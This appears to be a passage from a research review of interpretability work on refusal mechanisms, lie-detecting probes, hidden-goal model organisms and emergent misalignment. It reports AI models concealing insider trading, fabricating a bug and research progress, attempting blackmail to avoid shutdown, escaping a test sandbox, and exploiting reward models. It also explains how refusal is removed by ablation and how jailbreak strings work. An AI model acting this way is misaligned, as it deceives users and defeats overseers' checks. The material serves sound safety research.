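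Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Even so, adding any of them made models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded. For example, some stressed that the model was not human, and others that the request was illegal.

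Ablation gave a different result. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the direction for any one kind of refusal prevented no more than 14% of refusals of harmful prompts, while ablating a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds prevented 81%. Ablating the mixed direction also prevented the most refusals in the other two models, though in Qwen-7B one of the individual directions reached 74%.

A simple calculation shows why adding a direction can work when ablating it does not. Suppose later layers read refusal along a direction r, and a researcher uses another direction u whose cosine similarity to r is c. If both have length 1, the effects on what those layers read are

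- adding αu: a change of αc
- ablating u: a change of −(h · u)c

The researcher can make up for a small c by choosing a larger α, but can't choose h · u, which depends on the model's own activation. If that activation lies entirely along r, ablation removes only c² of the signal, or a quarter of it when c is 0.5. Many directions could therefore switch refusal on even if later layers read only one, so finding several directions that induce refusal is weak evidence that there are several mechanisms.

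Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine what the directions share. A core set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set appeared only with particular styles or topics. Mixtures of the main refusal features closely matched the 11 directions, so much of the difference between them may lie in how they combine the same features.

Circuit evidence supports the same conclusion. *What Drives Representation Steering?* compares three methods of making a refusal vector. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared at least about 90% of their connections. A circuit found for one vector also transmitted the effects of the others. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to carry most of the effect. Different vectors can therefore cause refusal by acting through much the same circuit.

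### From particular harms to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced a refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either substance alone, so its refusal must depend on the combination. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers built an attribution graph for that token. Across their examples, features for particular dangers activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to refusal features that promoted "I".

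Lindsey and colleagues then made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and many had strong virtual weights between them. These features fell into several loose groups, which fits the evidence for cones better than a single switch. Features for particular harms were active on ordinary text, while the general features were mostly active when a user made a harmful request. They therefore suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in its initial training, and that later training connects this knowledge to refusal. Their study of one jailbreak shows that circuits for continuing a fluent sentence can compete with the refusal circuit and delay its effect.

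Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the directions in earlier studies represent harm in general, not refusal itself. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding their refusal direction did not change the models' judgement of harm, which is evidence against this view. The two groups studied different models, and a direction's meaning may also depend on the layer and token where researchers measure it. Researchers may therefore be using the name "refusal direction" for different stages of the circuit.

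Ablation studies have found backups within the circuit. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, searched for sets of autoencoder features whose ablation stopped refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 110 such features, but 77 of them were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Ablation stopped refusals on about 600 of 861 prompts when it included these inactive features, but on only 372 when it left them out. Removing some features probably causes other, previously inactive ones to take over. An attribution graph of the intact model would not show those backups.

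Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found had descriptions related to programming or punctuation, not harm. The descriptions may be poor, or the features may perform general functions that refusal depends on, just as the transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong performed general functions that the game depended on.

### Harm pressure in multiple-choice questions

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (November 2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case where a model withholds an answer without openly refusing. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do harm. Adding these statements reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

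The researchers first tested whether Haiku still represented the right answers under harm pressure. It has a feature that responds to correct answers, and this feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. But certain attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and copy its letter were now often attending to the wrong one. The errors did not come from a later part of the model reversing a correct choice.

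The researchers traced this to the pairs of features that contribute to the heads' attention scores. Normally, a feature for needing an answer combines with the "correct answer" feature to raise the score of the right option. Under harm pressure, a second pair lowers it. This pair consists of features that detect harm and a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which in other conversations is active when the model notices harm in a request and offers an alternative. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

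| Pair of features | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Need an answer" and "correct answer" | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| "Refuse and redirect" and "harm" | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The heads would then favour the wrong option, even though the model still represents the other option as correct. In one of these heads, the negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature. Haiku therefore seems to avoid the correct option because it is harmful rather than because it is correct.

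Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers got the same result when they suppressed only its influence on where some of the middle-layer heads attended, which makes it less likely that the intervention worked through an unrelated mechanism. However, they tested the feature on the same 129 questions they had used to find it, and they present the work as preliminary.

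Changing the harm features had less predictable effects. Suppressing the main harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, although making the wrong option seem more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. Haiku may represent harm with many features across many layers, so suppressing one would leave the others in place. Part of the interaction also involved activity that the researchers' features did not capture.

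Changes in attention are the main mechanism in the multiple-choice questions, but a study of steering alone could easily have missed them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* found that preventing a refusal vector from changing where attention heads attended reduced the effect of steering by only about 9% on average. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that an added vector can skip steps that a model uses when it withholds an answer without steering.

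### Circuits on either side of the direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, give the most direct evidence that a direction and a circuit can describe the same process. They took the refusal direction at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and searched separately for the earlier connections that produce the activation's value along that direction and the later connections that carry that value's effect to the output.

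To find the earlier connections, they removed the direction throughout the model and let a small set of connections keep their normal activity. With 699 of 260,956 connections, the value along the direction returned to 98.8% of normal on 64 new prompts. They also ablated a separate set of 3,000 connections, and the model's score for beginning a refusal fell from 4.94 to −9.73. Ablating random sets of connections barely changed it. Finally, they restored only the value along the refusal direction at each token and left the rest of the damage in place. The score rose to 4.10:

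share recovered = (4.10 + 9.73) / (4.94 + 9.73) ≈ 94%

Those connections therefore contributed to the start of a refusal almost entirely through the direction, which explains why changing one direction can have such a large effect in this model.

The direction also helped the researchers find a better circuit. They searched for connections on each side of layer 15 and joined the two sets into a circuit of 10,699 connections. When only this circuit kept its normal activity, the model still refused 91% of harmful prompts, compared with 98% for the intact model. The model refused only 52% with a circuit of the same size found by searching from input to output in one step.

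The earlier circuit shows how the model can rebuild the refusal direction after someone removes it, but a harmful request may normally produce that direction in a different way. Refusal may also be an unusually simple case. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran a similar test on sycophancy. They told the model to be sycophantic in one run and not to be in another, then replaced activations from the first run with activations from the second. Replacing only the value along the sycophancy direction removed 30% of the instruction's effect on which answers the model preferred, while replacing the whole activation at the same layer removed 81%.

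A circuit can also show how a refusal fails. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction. When they added a nonsensical string that stopped the model from refusing, the heads attended to the string instead, and activation along the refusal direction fell to about its level for harmless requests. Vicuna may have stopped refusing for a similar reason, since its activations still indicated that the request was harmful under such an attack. But Arditi and colleagues studied only one such string in one model.

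### Predictions on new prompts

The single-direction account correctly predicted that interventions would work on harmful and harmless instructions not used to find the direction. Joad and colleagues found that it does less well on other kinds of refusal. Refusal may also be harder to control with a single direction in reasoning models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

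If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, a monitor that reads the harmfulness representation should catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor from the activations at the end of the instruction. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. It also kept working after further training made the model accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports improved safety without a loss of general ability.

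*SafeEvo* (2026) also tests circuits on new kinds of harmful request. It describes refusal circuits in three models that had not yet had safety training, and each circuit contains less than 1% of its model's parameters. Ablating these circuits stopped all refusals on a dataset unlike the one used to find the circuits, which is good evidence that the models need these parts to refuse. But each circuit on its own refused every harmful request, while the complete models refused only 15% to 48%. Something outside the circuits must normally suppress refusal, so predictions based on the circuits alone would badly overestimate how often these models refuse.

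Goel and colleagues used their circuit to search for other features that interacted negatively with "refuse and redirect" in the same attention heads, and found one for users listing medical symptoms. When a user asks for a diagnosis, Haiku typically declines and recommends a doctor, and it attends little to the symptoms, at least partly because of similar interactions. They found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Haiku offered a template for a genuine one. A circuit account should lead to predictions like these, though there are only a few examples so far.

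The mechanism may not extend to other models, even on multiple-choice questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, reports that models refuse less when they have to answer with a letter. Haiku, by contrast, kept withholding the information by choosing the wrong letter. Almost all the circuit tests so far involve changing a model and observing the result. A developer would also want to use the circuit to predict, before running the model, which unfamiliar requests it will fail to refuse.

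## Deception, and what would count as finding its mechanism

A refusal is usually easy to recognise from what a model writes, but a deceptive answer can look like an honest mistake. Researchers who want to explain deception therefore have to decide what counts as deception. A model can make a false statement because it has the facts wrong. It can also make a statement that it represents internally as false, perhaps because it is playing a liar in a story. Or it can make a false statement because the statement will mislead somebody.

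Anyone who knows the facts can tell when a model's statement is false. Researchers need evidence about the model's beliefs to show that it represents the statement as false. To show that it made the statement in order to mislead, they need evidence that it would have answered differently if the answer could not have misled anyone.

Researchers define lying and deception differently. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count any false statement that a model believes to be false as a lie, whatever its purpose. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, reserves "deceit" for outputs that misrepresent what the system knows and are intended both to mislead and to achieve an objective. Under the first definition, a perfect lie detector would flag a bluff that fools nobody but miss a model that deceives people by leaving something out.

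### Four ways to misread a deceptive output

Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it prints a plan to trade on insider information, and the second whether it prints a plan to admit this to the user or to hide it. A quarter of its outputs contain both a trade and a cover-up. These outputs look deceptive, but the cover-up was not selected for its effect on anyone.

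Researchers can make similar mistakes about language models, and Shkolnikov names four:

- Deferred commitment: they take a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had made the choice earlier.
- Selection misattribution: they take the answer a model happened to give as the one it preferred.
- Utility misattribution: they take a preference for a false answer as deceit, without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it.
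- Emergence misattribution: they take deceptive behaviour in a new setting as evidence that the model developed the strategy independently.

A guessing game shows how deferred commitment arises. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and inserted the reply "DONE". Because the text was identical in every run, each model's state was too, and it could not include a choice specific to one run. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the models' answers ranged over all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Luo and colleagues had asked a model about its secret at several points in a similar game and interpreted its changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the models had no choice to remember, and almost none when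 the prompt had stated one.

Selection misattribution is possible because models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they calculate. Shkolnikov asked yes-or-no questions about an equipment log in the prompt. With ordinary sampling settings, the false answer could be sampled in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

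For the other two errors, Shkolnikov adapted an experiment from 2023 in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its boss. In the new version, the model plays a trading system that has already made the trade, and a manager called Amy will ask whether it knew the news in advance. Before the model answers, Shkolnikov measures

preference for concealment = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

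where P is the probability of each answer. If the model hides the tip in order to mislead Amy, it should matter whether she already knows about it. With no money at stake, Amy's ignorance raised the preference by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

This is the most direct evidence in the study that models favour an answer because it will mislead. But the effect depended heavily on the wording. When "No" was the concealing answer, the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When Shkolnikov reversed the questions so that "Yes" concealed the tip, it shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. Telling the model to maximise returns also increased concealment, even when concealment would lose money. This suggests the model was not simply pursuing its stated goal, although it often failed checks of whether it understood the payoffs.

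Shkolnikov also tested where the strategy came from by comparing two prompts. The first gave the model an objective and a reason to hide the tip, and the second also told it to attribute the trade to public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so a motive alone had less effect than a motive with a ready-made plan. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective is the model's own rather than a product of its prompt or training.

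It is hard to see what could meet that standard, since everything a model does depends on its training and its input. The result about Amy matters more to developers. If a model hides information because the listener lacks it, developers need to predict when it will do so, wherever it learned the strategy. Shkolnikov's experiments identify something in the prompt that affects whether the model conceals information, but they don't show which parts of the model produce the effect.

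### Probes that try to detect lies

Most detectors that use a model's activations look for a sign that the model represents its own statement as false. One of the best known is a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Cooney and colleagues describe it, the method pairs factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, cuts the last five words off each statement, and trains a classifier on activations from the last five remaining tokens. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

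When Cooney and colleagues repeated this work, they found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of the average score of each reply. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies on a role-playing test, down from 96%.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is a problem if lies are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 replies are lies. The probe would catch about 73 of them and also flag about 999 honest replies:

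share of flagged replies that are lies = 73 / (73 + 999) ≈ 7%

A developer could still use a lie detector to choose replies for closer inspection, even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a certain goal.

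To test either hope, researchers need cases where they know that a model is lying. They usually train model organisms to say false things, but a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

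A model's confession does not prove that it has the trait it admits to. Llama 3.3 70B, on which many model organisms are based, falsely admitted to traits such as inventing citations in 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Some answers labelled as lies may also not be false. In one dataset, which puts models under the same kind of harm pressure that made Haiku choose wrong answers, an automated check disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies.

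Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One believes that every user is female. It used the feminine form when a user asked it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, but said no when asked whether it knew the user's gender. The researchers then compared detectors on these organisms and on models prompted to lie. For the "Did-You-Lie" probe, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. Another detector uses patterns in a model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.

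| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The two probes' AUROC of 0.75 means a randomly chosen lie still scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer three times out of four. But a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated lies from honest answers.

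A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning and replies to judge whether they were lying did best, at 0.82. This is partly because the researchers kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. They acknowledge that this makes the test somewhat circular, since they have to detect a lie by one method before they use it to test another. The test leaves out lies that no current method can confirm, and those may be the hardest to detect.

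More varied training data may improve probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families detect sabotage and catch deception that models do not put into words. Its comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe on Cooney and colleagues' organisms uses only lies where the written reasoning shows the hidden goal, so it cannot show how well either probe detects silent deception.

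### Graphs of unfaithful reasoning and a hidden goal

Even a perfect lie detector would not explain how a model came to say something false. Attribution graphs have partly explained this for a few prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced Haiku's steps from Dallas to Austin, also compared three examples of its written reasoning about mathematics.

In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really did work out the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the last example, Haiku needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user said that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer:

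4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

Haiku then gave 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers inhibited the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new answer. A similar hint did not change its answer to the square-root problem.

Someone with only that one transcript could check the cosine and find that it was wrong, but couldn't tell whether Haiku had guessed or worked back from the hint. The graph shows that Haiku worked back from the hint, but not that it represented its account as false or gave it to mislead the user. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, because the method did not trace what directs attention. The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find before they looked, and they studied too few examples to show how often Haiku reasons backwards like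 this.

The same team studied a model with a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about the biases from fictional documents. Further training rewarded it for satisfying some of them and penalised it for mentioning them. One feature, which responded to descriptions of these biases, was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the conversation format.

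They made graphs for three prompts and then suppressed the features related to the biases:

- After a one-line poem, the probability that the model would start a second verse about the poem itself fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, the model had told users to call 911 or to vote in 98% of samples. This fell to 6%.
- When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "vegetables" instead of "chocolate".

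Training had not directly rewarded the extra verses or the advice about 911, so these results suggest that one set of features supports a fairly general goal. But most of the influence on the chocolate answer came from recipe features that did not depend on the bias features, as if training had also produced a separate habit. Two answers that serve the same hidden goal can therefore come from partly different mechanisms.

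All three graphs show how the model pursues its goal, but none covers a conversation in which the model denies having that goal, which would be a clearer case of deception. The researchers also had two advantages that an auditor would usually lack, since they knew the goal in advance and had trained their transcoder on text that included the fictional documents about the biases.

### What internal evidence added to audits

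Marks and colleagues built this model for the auditing game in which players could make good progress just by searching the training data. Gurnee and colleagues later examined it with the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model is disposed to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as the model began its answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal.

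These words could give an auditor a lead without any training data. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to notice them among more ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant", and work out what they meant.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined four stages in the training of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they forced its reply to an ordinary coding request to begin with "I", the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating but before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. They may therefore reveal a disposition, but they do not show that the model is deceiving anyone in the current conversation.

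In audits of models that Anthropic planned to release, the lens was most useful where the transcript was ambiguous. An auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus did not mention this and described invented research progress instead. The transcript alone was consistent with Opus having overlooked the results. But the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while Opus was reading them, which suggests that it had recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it.

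In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as Opus switched to this plan, and "fake" before Opus had written any word related to deception. The transcript was enough to reveal the fabrication, but the lens gave an earlier sign of it and some evidence that Opus represented the bug as fake while planning to report it as real.

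The researchers tested the effect of such words in only one of their six audit cases, a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When they ablated the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. That 7% rate is close to the 8% rate of misaligned behaviour that Lindsey's group found in alignment tests after subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness.

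The transcripts already showed that Sonnet often recognised the test, and the ablation added evidence that this recognition was one reason for its good behaviour. It was not the only reason, because the model still declined to blackmail anyone in the other 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds. The problem may be growing, since Claude Mythos Preview appears to recognise tests even more than Opus 4.6 did, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

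A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of several cybersecurity incidents. Evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A transcript shows what Claude did, but investigators also need to know whether Claude still believed it was in a simulation. If it had realised the systems were real and continued anyway, the same actions would be much more worrying. The research organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

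Measurements of whether a model recognises that it is being tested could help such investigations if researchers first checked them in cases where they knew what the model believed. Shkolnikov urges similar care about an incident in July 2026, when models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. Shkolnikov considers this strong evidence of dangerous capabilities, but not of deceptive aims, because the task supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept the models working towards it.

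### Whether internal evidence can rule deception out

Findings like these can show that a model may be deceptive. A developer who wants to release a model needs evidence that it is not, which is harder to get. Some researchers have argued that interpretability is the best hope of getting it, because a capable AI could imitate good behaviour, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Nanda once believed this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025).

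Nanda agrees that tests of behaviour are unreliable but thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. Its tools make errors, superposition makes activations hard to read, and researchers who find no deception circuit may have missed one. Without a breakthrough, Nanda therefore does not expect either approach to make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable, which might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Nanda still wants to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, and later told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

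Several people who replied to Nanda's post agreed with its conclusion but questioned the alternatives. One doubted that developers could keep relying on a model's written reasoning, since future models may reason in a form that people cannot read. More recent reports from Anthropic and OpenAI about their models' written reasoning strengthen this objection.

Another commenter suggested a way to avoid having to prove that deception is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that an apparent explanation can include things nobody has understood, for example in the exact values of a sparse autoencoder's features, and that many parts that make sense individually might combine in unexpected ways. Nanda mainly doubted whether anyone could reach that level of understanding.

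A third commenter argued that developers may need to know only whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling, because each generation of models will tend either to hide its aims or to help make the next generation better aligned. An unreliable probe could measure this trend if it made the same errors on every generation. But training can change how well a probe works, as Cooney and colleagues' organisms show, so a fall in its readings might only mean that the probe had got worse.

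Nanda's case for combining methods depends on whether they miss different lies. Suppose that a probe and a person reading transcripts each miss 30% of lies. If their errors are independent, together they miss

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If a probe and a reader of transcripts miss the same lies, together they still miss 30%. A probe's value therefore depends mostly on how many lies it catches that the reader would miss. Researchers cannot measure this with model organisms chosen because their lies are visible in their written reasoning.

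### One mechanism or several

Some results suggest that different kinds of deception share a mechanism. Cooney and colleagues trained the Did-You-Lie probe on lies about which country a city is in. The probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when they prompted a model to deny knowing a user's gender. The word "fake" also appeared in several of the audits that used the Jacobian lens, but different circuits could write the same word to J-space.

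Other results suggest that deception has several mechanisms. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did no better than chance on the same prompted denials about gender, so what it detected was not common to every lie. The Did-You-Lie probe did worse when the denials came from training rather than a prompt. And the model with the hidden goal recommended chocolate partly because of a tendency that did not depend on its features for the goal.

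For refusal, researchers have found circuits on either side of a direction and tested whether different directions act through the same circuit. A similar experiment on deception could start from Shkolnikov's question about what Amy knows. Researchers would choose several kinds of deception, such as hiding an insider tip, denying a secret goal and deliberately failing a maths test. For each kind, they would write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the listener already knows the truth. They would then look for a representation that carries the effect of this difference, and copy it from the run with the unaware listener into the run with the aware one. The result would be

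share of the effect carried = (patched − aware) / (unaware − aware)

where each term is the model's preference for concealment. With invented preferences of 40% for an aware listener, 73% for an unaware one and 67% after copying, the share would be 27/33, or about 82%.

The important test would be to find the representation using one kind of deception and then copy it in examples of the other kinds. If it accounted for most of the effect in all of them, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If it worked only for the kind used to find it, deception would more likely involve several mechanisms. Researchers might also find a mixture, in which different circuits detect that someone could be misled but the same later circuit produces the false answer.

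Researchers would need to ask each question in both directions to avoid mistaking a tendency to say "No" for concealment. They would also have to check that the copied representation did not produce false answers in fiction or in ordinary factual questions, and that the model normally uses that representation. Otherwise they might find a false variable like the ones Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced. If deception turns out to be a family of mechanisms, developers will have to test a detector on each kind separately, and good results on lies about cities will be weak evidence that it can find a hidden goal.

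## Whether internal traits predict how training changes behaviour

Most of the experiments on refusal and deception changed a model's activations but not its weights. But developers keep changing the weights, and they want to know in advance what a new round of training will do. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, is a good test of any explanation because it sometimes changes behaviour unrelated to the examples.

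The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow flaw makes it behave badly in unrelated settings. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on the bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

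No one would expect this from the phrase "bad car advice", so the researchers looked inside the model for a better description of what the training had changed.

### The toxic persona feature

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features. Ten stood out for causing misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Steering the fine-tuned models against these ten features reduced their misalignment.

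The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Most of the others related to sarcasm or satire.

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers had picked the feature out of 2.1 million partly for how much it rose in some of the same models, which weakens this evidence. Better evidence comes from a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that the researchers rewarded for writing insecure code. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", although this training gave it only a score as feedback.

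### Why a narrow flaw might spread

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the bad personas because they make those answers more likely, and the rest of their behaviour comes along too. The idea resembles a mixture:

P(answer) = Σ P(persona) × P(answer given that persona)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toxic persona has a weight of 1% and writes insecure code 90% of the time, while the usual assistant has the other 99% and writes it 5% of the time. If the model updated these weights by Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code would give the toxic persona a weight of

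(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

A second example would raise it to about 77%. Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but it pushes in the same direction.

If this is right, good examples should reverse the change just as easily, even on another subject. The researchers retrained the model that had learned from insecure code, this time on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. In terms of the mixture, good health advice makes the toxic persona less likely without correcting a coding habit that the assistant has also picked up. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not completely returned to normal by the end of retraining.

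*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility: harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. The personas' weights might then matter less than changes in how each one behaves. To distinguish the two accounts, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in different personas as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful, a change in the weights of intact personas would be enough to explain it.

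### Warnings before behaviour changes

A feature is more useful to a developer if it changes before the behaviour does. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones:

| Training data | Bad examples when the feature clearly rose | Bad examples when misaligned answers appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

At 5%, the usual test of behaviour still gave a score of zero, so the feature gave an early warning of what more of the same data would do. It didn't show how much more data it would take to change the model's behaviour, and the two thresholds differ by a factor of three. A developer who stopped at 5% would also have to decide whether the warning was a false alarm or a sign of something the test had missed.

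One model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but its toxic persona feature had become more active, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The feature's increased activity correctly indicated a problem but did not show what the problem was.

The ten features together help a little in predicting which kind of misbehaviour to expect. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly bad advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them, as one would expect. However, this comparison used only one training run for each dataset, and no fine-tuned model showed quite the same mix of misbehaviour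 as GPT-4o did when steered with any single feature.

The persona account also doesn't explain some differences in how misaligned models become. When the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, but nobody could have predicted this difference from the features.

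Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it at will, and were comparing models before and after brief training. They also ranked features without using the test questions, by how much the features changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an auditor reading that list might have noticed them, but would then have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

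### Whether separately trained models share a direction

If fine-tuning amplifies something the model already has, different kinds of bad data should change the same thing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two findings consistent with this. Soligo and colleagues found that independently trained misaligned models had nearly the same direction for misalignment, and Arturi and colleagues found that different narrow tasks changed overlapping parts of the weights.

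Training might have created a direction found in a misaligned model, rather than used one that already existed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* addresses this by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, then comparing their role with that of random sets of the same size.

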